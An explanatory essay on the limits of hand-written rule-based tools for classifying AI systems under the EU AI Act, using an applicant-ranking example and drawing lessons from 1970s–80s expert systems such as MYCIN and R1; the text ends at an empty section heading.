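# The limits of rule-based compliance automation for general-purpose AI

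## What is rule-based compliance automation?

Rule-based compliance automation is software that applies hand-written if-then rules to a description of an AI system. It returns the legal duties that apply to the system, its possible hazards, or a verdict on whether it complies with the law.

Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. An employer uploads a job description and four hundred CVs, and the software puts the candidates in order of fit. A compliance tool of the simplest kind never touches the ranking software itself. It works from a form on which the company has entered facts, among them "purpose: recruitment", and it applies rules such as this one:

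> If a system's intended purpose is to recruit or select people, then it is a high-risk system under the EU AI Act.

The entry on the form matches the condition, so the tool returns "high-risk" and a list of what the company must do.

The purpose on the form is an attribute, meaning a recorded fact about a system that a rule can test. Other attributes might be the system's domain, its capabilities or the amount of computing used to train it. A rule assigns a conclusion to any system whose attributes meet a condition, and other rules can then use that conclusion as an attribute. For example, once a system is classified as high-risk, another rule can add a requirement to keep logs. Some tools store their attributes in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and relations that software can query and use to draw inferences. If the ontology records that CV ranking is a form of recruitment,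 the recruitment rule above also applies to a system whose form mentions only CV ranking.

A hazard is a state or property of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Risk is a quantity, which the Act defines as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). For example, a system that ranks job applicants has a hazard if it learned from a firm's past hiring decisions and those decisions favoured men. The size of the risk depends on how many women apply through the system and how often recruiters look below the top of the list.

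This approach suits a product with one job. But the employer could also paste the same four hundred CVs into a general assistant, such as a chatbot that drafts emails and debugs code. Such an assistant runs on a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and which developers can build into many different products. Nobody fixed the model's uses in advance, and its dangers often come from the combination of its abilities, the tools it can use and how someone has set it up. It is much less clear whether hand-written rules can keep up with such models than whether they can label a CV ranker.

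### Duties, compliance and hazards

A green tick on a compliance dashboard can refer to any of three questions. The duty question, which a lawyer would handle, is which duties apply to the system. The compliance question, for an auditor, is whether the system meets those duties. The hazard question, for a safety engineer, is what could go wrong when people use the system.

Product names add to the confusion. The European Commission, the EU's executive, offers a tool called the EU AI Act Compliance Checker, but it addresses which duties apply, not whether they have been met. The Czech Telecommunication Office's *Calculator* page says the tool gives an overview of whether and how the Act covers a given model or system, and warns that the output is neither legal advice nor an official position of the Commission. *Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) notes the same limit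 in a web application from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. The application predicts which requirements may apply but does not analyse whether the project satisfies them. The paper's own rule-based tool also assesses compliance.

Correct answers about which duties apply and whether a company complies with them can still fail to show whether a system is hazardous. Suppose the ranking company adds a module that books interviews. It matches recruiters' calendars with candidates' free hours, and candidates can ask for a sign-language interpreter or a longer slot. The European Commission's worked examples for recruitment include a very similar product, which the Commission exempts from the high-risk category because it does a narrow procedural task and has no part in choosing anyone. A compliance tool that reports "not high-risk" is therefore right, and the company cannot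 be in breach of the high-risk requirements because they do not apply. Now suppose that long slots are scarce, and that the module keeps offering candidates who need one a date after the employer has already made its choice. Deaf applicants then lose the job because their interviews are scheduled too late, even though the answers about duties and compliance were both correct.

For systems that do count as high-risk, the law closes this gap. It requires an adequate system for assessing and mitigating risks, so a vendor that has met every duty should have answered the hazard question. The software closes the gap less fully, because a person still has to carry out the assessment, and the rule may receive only an attribute such as "risk assessment: yes", which is the same whether the assessment was thorough or careless.

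### The EU AI Act in outline

The example is based on Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its duties apply to particular uses of AI, and a separate set applies to general-purpose models.

The EU AI Act bans some practices outright. The European Commission's overview lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. High-risk AI remains legal but carries heavy obligations covering risk assessment, the quality of training data, logging, documentation, information for the customer, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Lighter transparency rules apply to systems such as chatbots, whose users should know that they are dealing with a machine. The Act adds no rules for most other AI, such as spam filters.

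The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. One applies to an AI system that is a product covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if the product must also pass an assessment by an outside body. This can include AI in lifts and toys.

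Even this route, which looks mechanical, requires judgement about hazards. An amendment of July 2026 provides that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, performance optimisation and similar functions is not a safety component. Under a further paragraph, however, such a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. Anyone recording whether a system is a safety component must therefore first work out what happens when it fails, so answering the duty question here requires answering part of the hazard question.

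The other route is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The applicant ranker falls under point 4(a), which covers systems "intended to be used for the recruitment or selection of natural persons", including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex III*). "Intended" refers to the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents.

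The plain rule from the beginning is too blunt for this text, because Article 6(3) contains exceptions. The interview scheduler benefits from one, and so does a program that only confirms an applicant's professional licence against an official register. A system that profiles people cannot use the exceptions at all. A better rule would be:

> If a system's intended purpose is to recruit or select people, and either it profiles people or no exception applies, then it is a high-risk system.

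The ranker stays high-risk under the better rule. In the Commission's analysis, this is true even if recruiters are free to override its list, since the ranking is still a primary input to the decision.

General-purpose models fall under a separate regime, which applies to the model itself rather than to any use of it. Their providers have transparency and copyright duties, and providers of models that may pose systemic risks must also assess and mitigate those risks. Both regimes can apply to one piece of software. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, books interviews and drafts rejection emails. If the agent's provider builds it on another company's model, the model's developer is responsible for the model, and the agent's provider is responsible for the agent, which is a high-risk system. The employer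 that uses the agent has further obligations.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, or Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current schedule.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the original prohibitions |
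| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of these, of the prohibitions and of the general-purpose model duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in Annex I products |

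The applicant ranker is thus already correctly labelled "high-risk" in December 2026, but the obligations that come with the label are still a year away. They may apply even later, because a system on the market before 2 December 2027 is subject to them only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. To give the vendor a usable answer, a tool needs the date of first sale, a record of later redesigns and some information about who the customers are.

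### Why people automate

The usual argument for automating compliance is cost. Before the Act passed, the Commission estimated that reviewing one AI system's documentation would take between one and two and a half days and cost €3,000 to €7,500. Marino and colleagues cite this estimate in arguing for their tool, but it covers only checking the paperwork for AI that serves as a safety component in a product, not the work of complying. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites much higher estimates for the whole burden, one of up to 17 per cent of an AI system's total cost and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. These figures measure different things, and none shows how much a given vendor would save by automating. Marino and colleagues left to future work a comparison of their tool with manual review on accuracy, speed and cost.

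The stronger argument for automation is that reviews have to be repeated. Most companies can afford one review at a few thousand euros, but developers try out many combinations of models and datasets, often from outside suppliers, and each swap can change the legal answer. Some also keep retraining a product on new data after release. Marino and Lane point out that such a system may already have changed by the time a human assessor finishes. Legislators have accepted some automation too. The Act requires the AI Office, the Commission's arm for AI, to produce a questionnaire, "including through an automated tool", for organisations that must assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights.

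None of this favours hand-written rules in particular. Marino and Lane want an automatic inspector but leave open whether it consists of rules, a language model or a set of tests, so the case for rules has to rest on how well rules perform.

### What "keeping up" means

Three tests apply to that performance: coverage, correctness and currency. A tool can do well on one and badly on another.

Coverage is whether the tool gives an answer for a system or use that its developers did not anticipate, or at least signals that it has none. A tool with only the recruitment rule might be right every time the rule fired and still give no answer about a medical chatbot. The danger is that a user mistakes an empty result for clearance. Missing facts create a similar risk. Marino and Lane warn that an inspector without all the relevant information may pass a system that should fail.

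Correctness concerns the cases that the rules cover, and the direction of an error matters. Suppose a tool judges 100 systems, of which 60 comply with the law and 40 do not. It clears 50 systems, of which 45 comply, and flags the other 50, of which 35 do not. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is therefore 80 per cent. Its precision, the share of cleared systems that comply, is 45 out of 50, or 90 per cent. Its recall, the share of compliant systems that it clears, is 45 out of 60, or 75 per cent. Fifteen companies spend money on repairs they did not need, and five unlawful systems are released as compliant. Marino and Lane consider the second error more serious, so they put precision ahead of recall.

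Such figures are scarce for actual tools. According to Marino and Lane, the few existing benchmarks test only inspectors that rely on language models. Any benchmark would also need experts to agree on the right verdict for each system, and Marino and Lane concede that real grey areas in the law would put their whole programme in doubt.

To pass the currency test, a tool must keep up with changes to both the system and the law. It falls out of date if the ranking company retrains its model and nobody updates the attributes on the form. It also falls out of date if the law changes and nobody updates the tool's rules. Before the Omnibus, the high-risk rules for recruitment software were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the postponement took effect six days before that date. A tool that still held the old date a week later would have listed the company's duties as binding sixteen months early.

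## How do existing tools get from system attributes to a verdict?

The company that sells the applicant ranker may be unable to fill in a compliance form by itself. If it bought a language model from one supplier and a collection of old CVs from another, only those suppliers know how they gathered, cleaned and tested what they sold. Marino and colleagues' tool, Compliance Cards, therefore splits the form into separate cards. The company fills in a project card for the whole product, and the suppliers fill in a data card for each dataset and a model card for each model. A ranker with one model and three datasets has five cards. Suppliers can post their cards online next to the model or dataset, so the company does not have to contact them.

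Every card is a list of attributes, each paired with a value from a fixed set of answers, such as yes, no or a whole number. This makes the cards easy for a program to process, but they can't record a qualified answer such as "yes, but only for the German CVs".

Some entries on the project card, such as whether the project is an AI system or a general-purpose model, determine which requirements apply to everything else. Marino and colleagues call these dispositive attributes. A Python program of if-then statements then works through all the cards together. For the ranker, a run would go roughly as follows. The project card gives recruitment as the purpose, so the program classifies the product as high-risk. The Act's requirements for training data then apply, so the program checks each data card for the corresponding entries. If one of the three datasets has not been examined for bias, the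 program predicts that the product as a whole does not comply. The company can replace that dataset and run the program again immediately.

Marino and colleagues left the evaluation of their tool to future work, but they write that other designs "may scale better to unseen AI projects". This is because if a product has a dangerous feature that no card has a line for, the program returns the same verdict as it would without the feature.

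### The recruitment rule, line by line

For the ranking company, the most important step is the one that produces the high-risk label. With the exceptions of Article 6(3) written out, the rule looks like this:

```
IF the purpose is not to recruit or select people
    THEN stop, and try the rules for the other Annex III uses

IF the system profiles people
    THEN high-risk

IF the system does at least one of these:
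      - performs a narrow procedural task
      - improves the result of a finished human activity
      - detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them,
        and leaves the finished human assessment alone
        unless a person properly reviews it
      - performs a preparatory task for an assessment
   AND it is not part of a larger system that influences the decision
    THEN not high-risk: write down the reasons and register the system

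OTHERWISE high-risk
```

The order matters: the profiling line comes before the exceptions because it overrides them.

The European Commission's draft guidelines give an example of each of the four exceptions. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for performs a narrow procedural task. Software that flags contradictions in a finished report improves a completed human activity. Software that looks for anomalies in a teacher's past grading detects patterns in decisions, and software that finds the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim does preparatory work. The Commission reads all four exceptions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a provider that relies on an exception must document why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which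 exception applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone.

The applicant ranker reaches the second test, which is whether the system profiles people. The Commission's guidelines define profiling by three elements: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and it aims to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their performance at work. A program that scores CVs for fit with a job meets all three.

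Suppose the company's lawyer disputes the last element, arguing that the software compares documents, not people. The rule then moves on to the exceptions, and none of them applies. The Commission does not accept scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task, or an evaluation of a specific case as preparatory. The other two exceptions require a completed human assessment, and the ranker runs before the recruiter has assessed anyone. The last line therefore also returns "high-risk."

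### Which inputs are facts

A program can apply this rule in a fraction of a second once it has the inputs. Some inputs are facts the company can look up, while others already contain most of the legal analysis.

| Input | Fact or judgement? |
|---|---|
| Does the software process CVs automatically? | Fact |
| Do the CVs contain personal data? | Fact |
| Is the purpose recruitment? | Mostly fact, since the company's own documents state the purpose, but someone has to interpret them |
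| Does the software evaluate people? | Judgement about what the output is for |
| Is the task narrow or preparatory? | Judgement about its role in the hiring decision |
| Does a person properly review the result? | Judgement about the quality of the review |
| Is it part of a larger system that influences the decision? | Judgement about how the parts work together |

The judgements can depend on small details. The Commission compares two programs that write job descriptions. The first turns a recruiter's list of tasks and necessary qualifications into text, and the Commission exempts it. The second works out the qualifications itself from a general description of the position, and the Commission classifies it as high-risk because the choice of qualifications affects who can get the job. A form might have identical entries for both programs under purpose, customer and underlying model. To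 tell them apart, it would need a question about who chooses the qualifications, and its author would have to know that this matters.

The exceptions suit software well in one respect, because the list is closed and the Commission states that there is no separate assessment of whether a system is dangerous beyond the four conditions. But the Commission also wants each condition read in light of a general principle that the system should not materially influence the outcome of the decision. The person who ticks "preparatory task" therefore still has to consider the system's influence on hiring, but the program receives only the tick.

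### Ontologies and shapes

Some tools store their attributes in an ontology, which is meant to make these entries more orderly. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents two vocabularies that work together. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has 56 classes for general concepts such as purpose, domain and risk, and relations that connect them. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) supplies more specific terms. Its 402 classes include 118 purposes, 11 domains, 32 capabilities and 44 risk sources (things that can give rise to a risk, such as hazards).

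To describe a system, an analyst links it to terms from these lists. One example is Proctify, an invented product that watches students through their webcams during online exams. Its domain is education, its purpose is to detect prohibited behaviour during a test, its capability is facial recognition, its user is an instructor and its subjects are students. Golpayegani and colleagues use these five concepts to decide whether a system falls under Annex III. The applicant ranker would have employment as its domain, recruitment as its purpose, a recruiter as its user and job applicants as its subjects.

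The rules are written in SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, a web standard for checking whether a description fits a given pattern, or "shape". Programmers normally use it to catch faulty data, so it produces a report only when a description fails to fit. In *Semantic Patterns of Prohibited AI Systems in the EU AI Act*, Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis therefore write each prohibition as a shape that requires a system not to match the forbidden pattern. A system that does match fails the check, and the report includes the text of the clause it may violate.

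Because nested shapes are hard to read, the same paper also gives its rule for manipulative AI in a simpler if-then language. In plain words, the rule is:

```
IF   the system uses a deceptive technique
AND  the system's subject is a person
AND  the system carries a risk of impaired decision-making
AND  the impaired decision leads to harm of extremely high severity
     to a person
THEN Article 5(1)(a) prohibits the system
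```

The worked example is a chatbot that impersonates someone's friend to get money out of them. Its description lists impersonation as a deceptive technique, the money transfer as impaired decision-making, and the financial loss as harm of extremely high severity. Every condition matches, so the rule returns "prohibited". But whoever wrote the description had already made the difficult judgements. The Act's term is "significant harm", whereas the rule matches only the value "extremely high", so an analyst who rated the same loss one step lower would get no match. Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis acknowledge that only a risk assessment can supply the entries on consequences, impact and severity, and that their framework does not replace legal advice.

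Small slips in the description can also stop a rule from matching. In the published version, the chatbot's purpose appears under two names, one with the word "in" and one without, and software treats these as two unrelated things. This does no harm here because the rule does not test the purpose, but a rule that checked the type of purpose would fail to match.

It is hard to tell how reliable the ontologies are in general. Golpayegani and colleagues demonstrate them on three cases: Proctify, Uber's facial recognition check on its drivers, and VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate whether an attacker will assault a victim of domestic violence again. They chose only cases that were very likely to be high-risk. The cases therefore show that the vocabulary can describe high-risk systems, but they don't include any borderline systems or harmless ones that a rule might wrongly flag.

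Golpayegani and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation was limited and point to the uptake of their work as further evidence. Among 121 works that cite the two ontologies, they count 22 that reuse AIRO and 8 that reuse VAIR, with IBM and Nokia Bell Labs among the users. This uptake is good evidence that people find the vocabulary convenient, but weaker evidence that the verdicts are right, since only two of the works evaluated any part of the vocabulary.

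The ontologies also leave out the Act's duties for general-purpose models, for which the Act prescribes a different risk management process. AIRO has a class for such models, so an analyst can record that the ranker contains one, but the rules then assess only the ranker.

### Questionnaires

Few small companies will describe their systems in an ontology language. The two best-known public tools use a questionnaire, in which each answer determines the next question and the last page lists the duties.

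The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* publishes its entire logic as a flowchart, so users can trace how it reached a result. The order of the questions matters because one answer can change the meaning of another. The Act gives the heaviest duties to the provider, normally the company that develops and sells a system. An employer that buys the applicant ranker and resells it under its own name also becomes a provider, but only if the system is high-risk. The institute moved the questions about risk category earlier because some users' roles depend on the answers.

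The European Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* is still in beta, according to the Commission's page. The law firm ZwillGen tried it out in *The EU's AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025) and found it useful for people who already understand their system well. It leads them through explicit steps to the right articles of the Act. But users must identify their own role and know whether they have a general-purpose model or a system built on one. In ZwillGen's experience, clients need the most help with these questions.

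The firm found a similar problem in the checker's first step, which establishes whether the Act applies at all. The checker lists five elements of the legal definition of an AI system, but gives users who do not tick all five no guidance on the doubtful ones. The tester ticked three, and the tool placed the system outside the Act. The pop-up explanations mostly repeated the official text. One element of the definition is a degree of autonomy, and the ranker's vendor might reasonably wonder whether the software has any when a recruiter makes every final decision. If the vendor leaves that box empty, the checker places the ranker outside the Act before the vendor has entered anything about recruitment. ZwillGen advises companies to treat the checker as a starting review and "not a decision engine".

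Doubts like this are common. The Future of Life Institute cites a study of 106 AI systems in companies by appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI. The study classified 18 per cent of the systems as high-risk and 42 per cent as low-risk, but could not classify the other 40 per cent. The unclear cases clustered in several areas, including employment. The study came before the Commission's guidelines, which have probably settled some of the unclear cases. Still, a questionnaire that allows only yes or no answers gives unclear systems a definite result that looks the same as any other.

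### From intended use to risks

*Usage Governance Advisor* (Daly, Rooney and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from IBM researchers that starts instead with a few sentences about what the user wants to do with AI. In the paper's example, the user wants a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms and gives advice. A language model uses the description to draft answers to a questionnaire, with questions such as what kind of task this is and whether the data include personal information. The user checks the answers and confirms the task, in this case text generation. The system then connects the answers to risks, such as toxic output, and proposes a suitable model, tests for that model and ways to reduce each risk.

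A knowledge graph stores the connections between these items as links, each joining two things, such as a model and its licence. The graph takes its basic vocabulary for risks from AIRO and its list of risks from IBM's own catalogue, the AI Risk Atlas. Links to three other catalogues record whether a risk has an exact counterpart there or only a related one. The system can use the graph to choose tests that fit the use. Daly and colleagues note that a program that writes text needs a test for toxic language, but one that only picks names out of documents hardly does. For the applicant ranker, tests for bias would matter far more than tests for rude replies.

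People wrote the ontology and curated the recommended actions, but a language model makes several of the judgements, linking answers to risks and rating the severity of each risk as high, medium or low. In one example, the training data contain personal information and the risk score is 52 per cent. The model outputs "medium", with a note that missing details might raise the level.

Daly and colleagues tested the questionnaire on 42 artificial descriptions with human-checked answers. A small language model got 73 per cent of the multiple-choice questions and 81 per cent of the yes-or-no questions right. If errors were independent, a form with ten yes-or-no questions would be entirely correct only about 12 per cent of the time (0.81 to the tenth power). Multiple-choice accuracy rose to 91.5 per cent when the system could suggest several answers and let the user choose. But this figure counts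 a list as correct if it includes the right answer and no more than two others, so the user must still recognise the right one. The model dates from 2024 and had about eight billion parameters, so current models would probably do much better.

The system scores each candidate model 1, 0 or −1 on each test, depending on whether the model does better than, as well as or worse than the average of a reference group. It then weights the scores by the customer's priorities. A model that scores 1 for bias is therefore less biased than the group's average, but it and the whole group might still be too biased for hiring.

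### From legal duties to risk sources

A compliance tool that stops at the verdict "high-risk" gives the ranking company a list of duties but little idea of what might go wrong with its product. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) tried to trace these duties back to the risks behind them. They split the articles on high-risk systems into 111 statements and removed those that put no obligation on a company, such as permissions and duties of the Commission, which left 87 requirements. Four raters then sorted these into three groups. Only 27 (31 per cent) dealt directly with a source of risk specific to AI, while 40 called for a process and 20 for a document.

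Two researchers then derived a list of 40 risk sources from the text of the requirements. Some fit the applicant ranker closely. Article 10 covers unrepresentative and biased data, which is the problem with a ranker trained on past decisions that favoured men. Article 14 covers automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which is the problem if recruiters never look below the top ten names. With this list, a rule that returns "high-risk" could also return the risks to investigate, each with a reference to the law.

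The list would be incomplete by design. Article 9 requires the provider to identify the known and foreseeable risks of its own system but does not list them. All 18 of the article's requirements ended up in the process group. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore call their 40 entries a minimum and a starting point. Their list omits distribution shift, where the data a system receives in use come to differ from its training data, and emergent behaviour, meaning abilities or tendencies that nobody planned.

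Even the minimum depended on the raters' judgement. At least one rater saw a risk specific to AI in 44 of the 87 requirements, and the weighted vote kept 27. Agreement on this group was the lowest of the three, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. All four raters worked in AI engineering or research at the same institution, and lawyers might have classified the requirements differently.

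### One wrong entry

All of these designs depend on their inputs. Marino and Lane set three conditions for the information an automatic inspector receives. It has to be comprehensive, covering everything relevant to compliance, including facts that only determine which rules apply, such as the intended use or whether the system is open source. It has to be concurrent, reflecting the system as it is now, including its latest logs and any attack in progress. And it has to be attestable, so that someone can verify what an untrusted supplier has reported.

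Marino and Lane regard the first two conditions as hard logistical work. The third is an open research problem, because a supplier may refuse to show anyone the data or model. Marino and colleagues mention two partial solutions for their cards. One is a cryptographic proof that a model has a certain accuracy, which reveals nothing else about the model but can be slow to compute. The other is to have a platform such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, run the tests on its own servers and sign the results. Both would help verify facts, but neither could confirm that a task is "preparatory", because no measurement can establish that.

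The correct entries for the applicant ranker are "recruitment" for purpose, "yes" for profiling and "none" for exceptions. The table shows what the recruitment rule returns when the company gets some of these entries wrong.

| False entries | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| None | High-risk | Yes |
| Profiling: "no" | High-risk, since no exception applies | Yes |
| Exception: "preparatory task" | High-risk, since the system profiles people | Yes |
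| Profiling: "no" and exception: "preparatory task" | Not high-risk | No |
| Purpose: "document management" | Not high-risk | No |

The rule still gives the correct verdict if there is a mistake about either profiling or the exceptions, but not if there are mistakes about both. The two mistakes are likely to occur together, because a company that thinks of its product as a way to sort documents will deny that it profiles anyone and will also call the task preparatory.

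Nothing else in the process corrects a false entry about the system's purpose. If the company enters "document management", the recruitment rule never runs, and no other rule in Annex III applies. Even if a data card correctly records that nobody examined the old CVs for bias, the program checks that entry only for high-risk systems. A false entry about the purpose therefore removes all 87 requirements, while a false entry about logging would lead to only one wrong result.

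For some products, a single mistake about profiling is enough to produce the wrong verdict. The European Commission describes a tool that compares recruiters' decisions with the firm's earlier ones to find inconsistencies. This could fall under the exception for detecting patterns in past decisions, but the tool also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. That counts as profiling, so the tool is high-risk. A vendor who associates profiling only with applicants would answer "no" to a question about profiling in good faith, and the rule, correctly applied, would classify the tool as not high-risk.

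## Why did expert systems work in narrow domains and fail outside them?

The tools that classify the applicant ranker belong to the same family as the expert systems that researchers and companies built in the 1970s and 1980s, which solved problems in one field by applying rules taken from human experts. Some performed as well as the specialists whose rules they used, and a few saved their owners a lot of money, but many others ended up unused. Their history is useful here because people tested some of them carefully and relied on them for years, whereas few tests of compliance tools have been published.

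### How an expert system works

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules, and the inference engine applies them to the facts of a case. The inference engine contains no knowledge of the field, so a programmer can replace rules about infections with rules about engines without changing the program that applies them.

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections of the blood and later on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. *Knowledge Based Systems*, a University of Calgary introduction to the field, reproduces one of its rules. In plain words:

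```
IF   the patient has a primary infection of the blood
AND  the sample came from a part of the body that is normally sterile
AND  the bacteria probably entered through the gut
THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that they are Bacteroides
```

The 0.7 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. A value of 1 means certainty, but the values are not probabilities. If the doctor is only 0.8 certain that the bacteria entered through the gut, the engine multiplies 0.7 by 0.8 to get 0.56. If another rule supports the same conclusion with 0.5, the engine adds half of the remaining 0.44, which raises the value to 0.78. The recruitment rule cannot record this kind of doubt because the form allows only "yes" or "no" for profiling.

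MYCIN worked by backward chaining, which starts from a question and looks for rules that could answer it. To identify the bacteria, the engine finds the rule above, among others, and checks its conditions. If it has no value for the route of entry, it looks for rules that could supply one, and if there are none, it prompts the doctor for the value. In a sample consultation about a 55-year-old man with a blood infection, the doctor answers fifteen questions, mostly with one word, before the program lists two likely organisms.

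Forward chaining starts from the facts and applies whatever rules they satisfy. R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used under the name XCON to configure its VAX computers, worked this way. It compared the customer's order with all its rules, picked one whose conditions held, and added the result to its description of the partly configured computer. The new description satisfied other rules, and the cycle repeated until none applied. McDermott, R1's main developer, explains in *The Formative Years* (1981) that when several rules matched at once, R1 chose the one that matched the most facts, on the assumption that this rule was written for a special case.

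A tool can take a completed form about the applicant ranker, derive that the ranker is high-risk, and then derive the resulting duties, or it can start with the question of whether the ranker is high-risk and request only the facts needed to answer it.

### How well MYCIN and R1 performed

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports the best evidence for MYCIN, a blinded trial. A physician who did not know the program's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. The team ran a written summary of each case through MYCIN and gave the same summaries to five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions.

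Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They did not know who had written each prescription or that one came from a program. They rated each as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable, share of 80 ratings | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
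|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, so the trial supports the claim that it was about as good as the specialists, but hardly that it was better. The ratings also show how much the experts disagreed. The evaluators rejected 35 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions and 44.5 per cent of the Stanford faculty's. In one case, MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin, but the other four evaluators marked it unacceptable because they wanted a second drug as well.

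Yu and colleagues attribute part of the result to the program's thoroughness. A program checks for every disease in its rules each time, whereas a doctor has to think of a rare disease to recognise it. In a case of tuberculous meningitis, the subtle clue was a week of headaches and other symptoms before admission, and five prescribers failed to give an effective drug.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases are a small sample. But the choice of cases, more than their number, limits what the trial can show about how widely such programs work. Every patient had infectious meningitis, so the trial did not test what MYCIN would do with a patient who had something else.

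The evidence of R1's performance comes mainly from daily use. DEC let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most orders were unique. A typical computer had about 90 components. R1 worked out which components were missing from an order, added them and drew diagrams of how everything fitted together. In late 1979 DEC ran 50 recent orders through it, and six experts examined the output, spending eight hours on the first order alone. They found 12 mistakes, so at least 38 orders were right. Ten of the mistakes concerned details that the human configurers did not work out at all.

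By 1986 R1/XCon configured more than 97 per cent of orders for VAX-11 systems, according to *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986). That figure measures coverage. A Middlesex University lecture note, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, puts the program's accuracy at 95 to 98 per cent and its total at 80,000 orders by 1986, but does not explain how accuracy was measured. Both the note and Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the savings at $25 million a year.

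### What the two domains had in common

Both programs had a closed vocabulary. By the time of the test, R1's catalogue listed 420 components, with eight to ten facts about each, and covered everything a customer could order for that computer. MYCIN accepted only single words and standard phrases, so it did not have to interpret a doctor's free-form description of a patient.

People could also check the answers. Technicians built computers from R1's diagrams, so they would find a missing part or a cable that was too short during assembly. Checking MYCIN's answers was harder, as the evaluators' disagreements show. But the hospital eventually identified the organism in each case, so Yu and colleagues could establish whether the prescribed drugs would have worked against it.

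Finally, both fields had experts who did the same task all the time. Bobrow and colleagues consider this essential and suggest choosing a task that takes an expert an hour or two. A much shorter task may not be worth automating, and a longer one probably requires knowledge without clear limits. They turned down a request for a program to design device controllers because every controller had different requirements, so experience with one would not have helped much with the next. They also warn against tasks that depend on common sense or on understanding human intentions. This is a problem for automating compliance with the EU AI Act, because the most important attribute under the Act is the purpose a provider intends.

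R1 might have failed if its first domain had been somewhat broader. McDermott thought DEC would probably never have adopted the program if his team had started with the company's older PDP-11 computers, as it nearly did. Configuring a PDP-11 was in principle the same task as configuring a VAX, but the PDP-11 catalogue was more than ten times as large, and the constraints on how parts could go together were less specific.

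### Brittleness

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, gave an example of failure at the edge of such a domain in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). He wrote that if a doctor tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were over. Cholera kills through severe diarrhoea, and the urgent treatment is to replace the lost fluid.

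MYCIN can make this mistake even if all its rules are true. Tetracycline does work against cholera bacteria, and the program's task was to match drugs to bacteria. The mistake comes from what MYCIN could not represent. According to McCarthy, it could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. Bobrow and colleagues add that it had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatment helps. These gaps did little harm for meningitis, because the specialists behind the rules had already considered the patient's survival when they recommended a drug. Nobody had done this for cholera, and the program lacked the facts needed to infer that the patient needs fluids first.

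McCarthy called expert systems brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually do not detect their own limits. The word now describes programs that tend to fail abruptly, often without warning, on cases their designers did not foresee. Human experts' performance tends to decline more gradually outside their specialty. A meningitis specialist who has never treated cholera might choose the wrong dose but would notice that the patient was dying of dehydration.

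### No warning at the boundary

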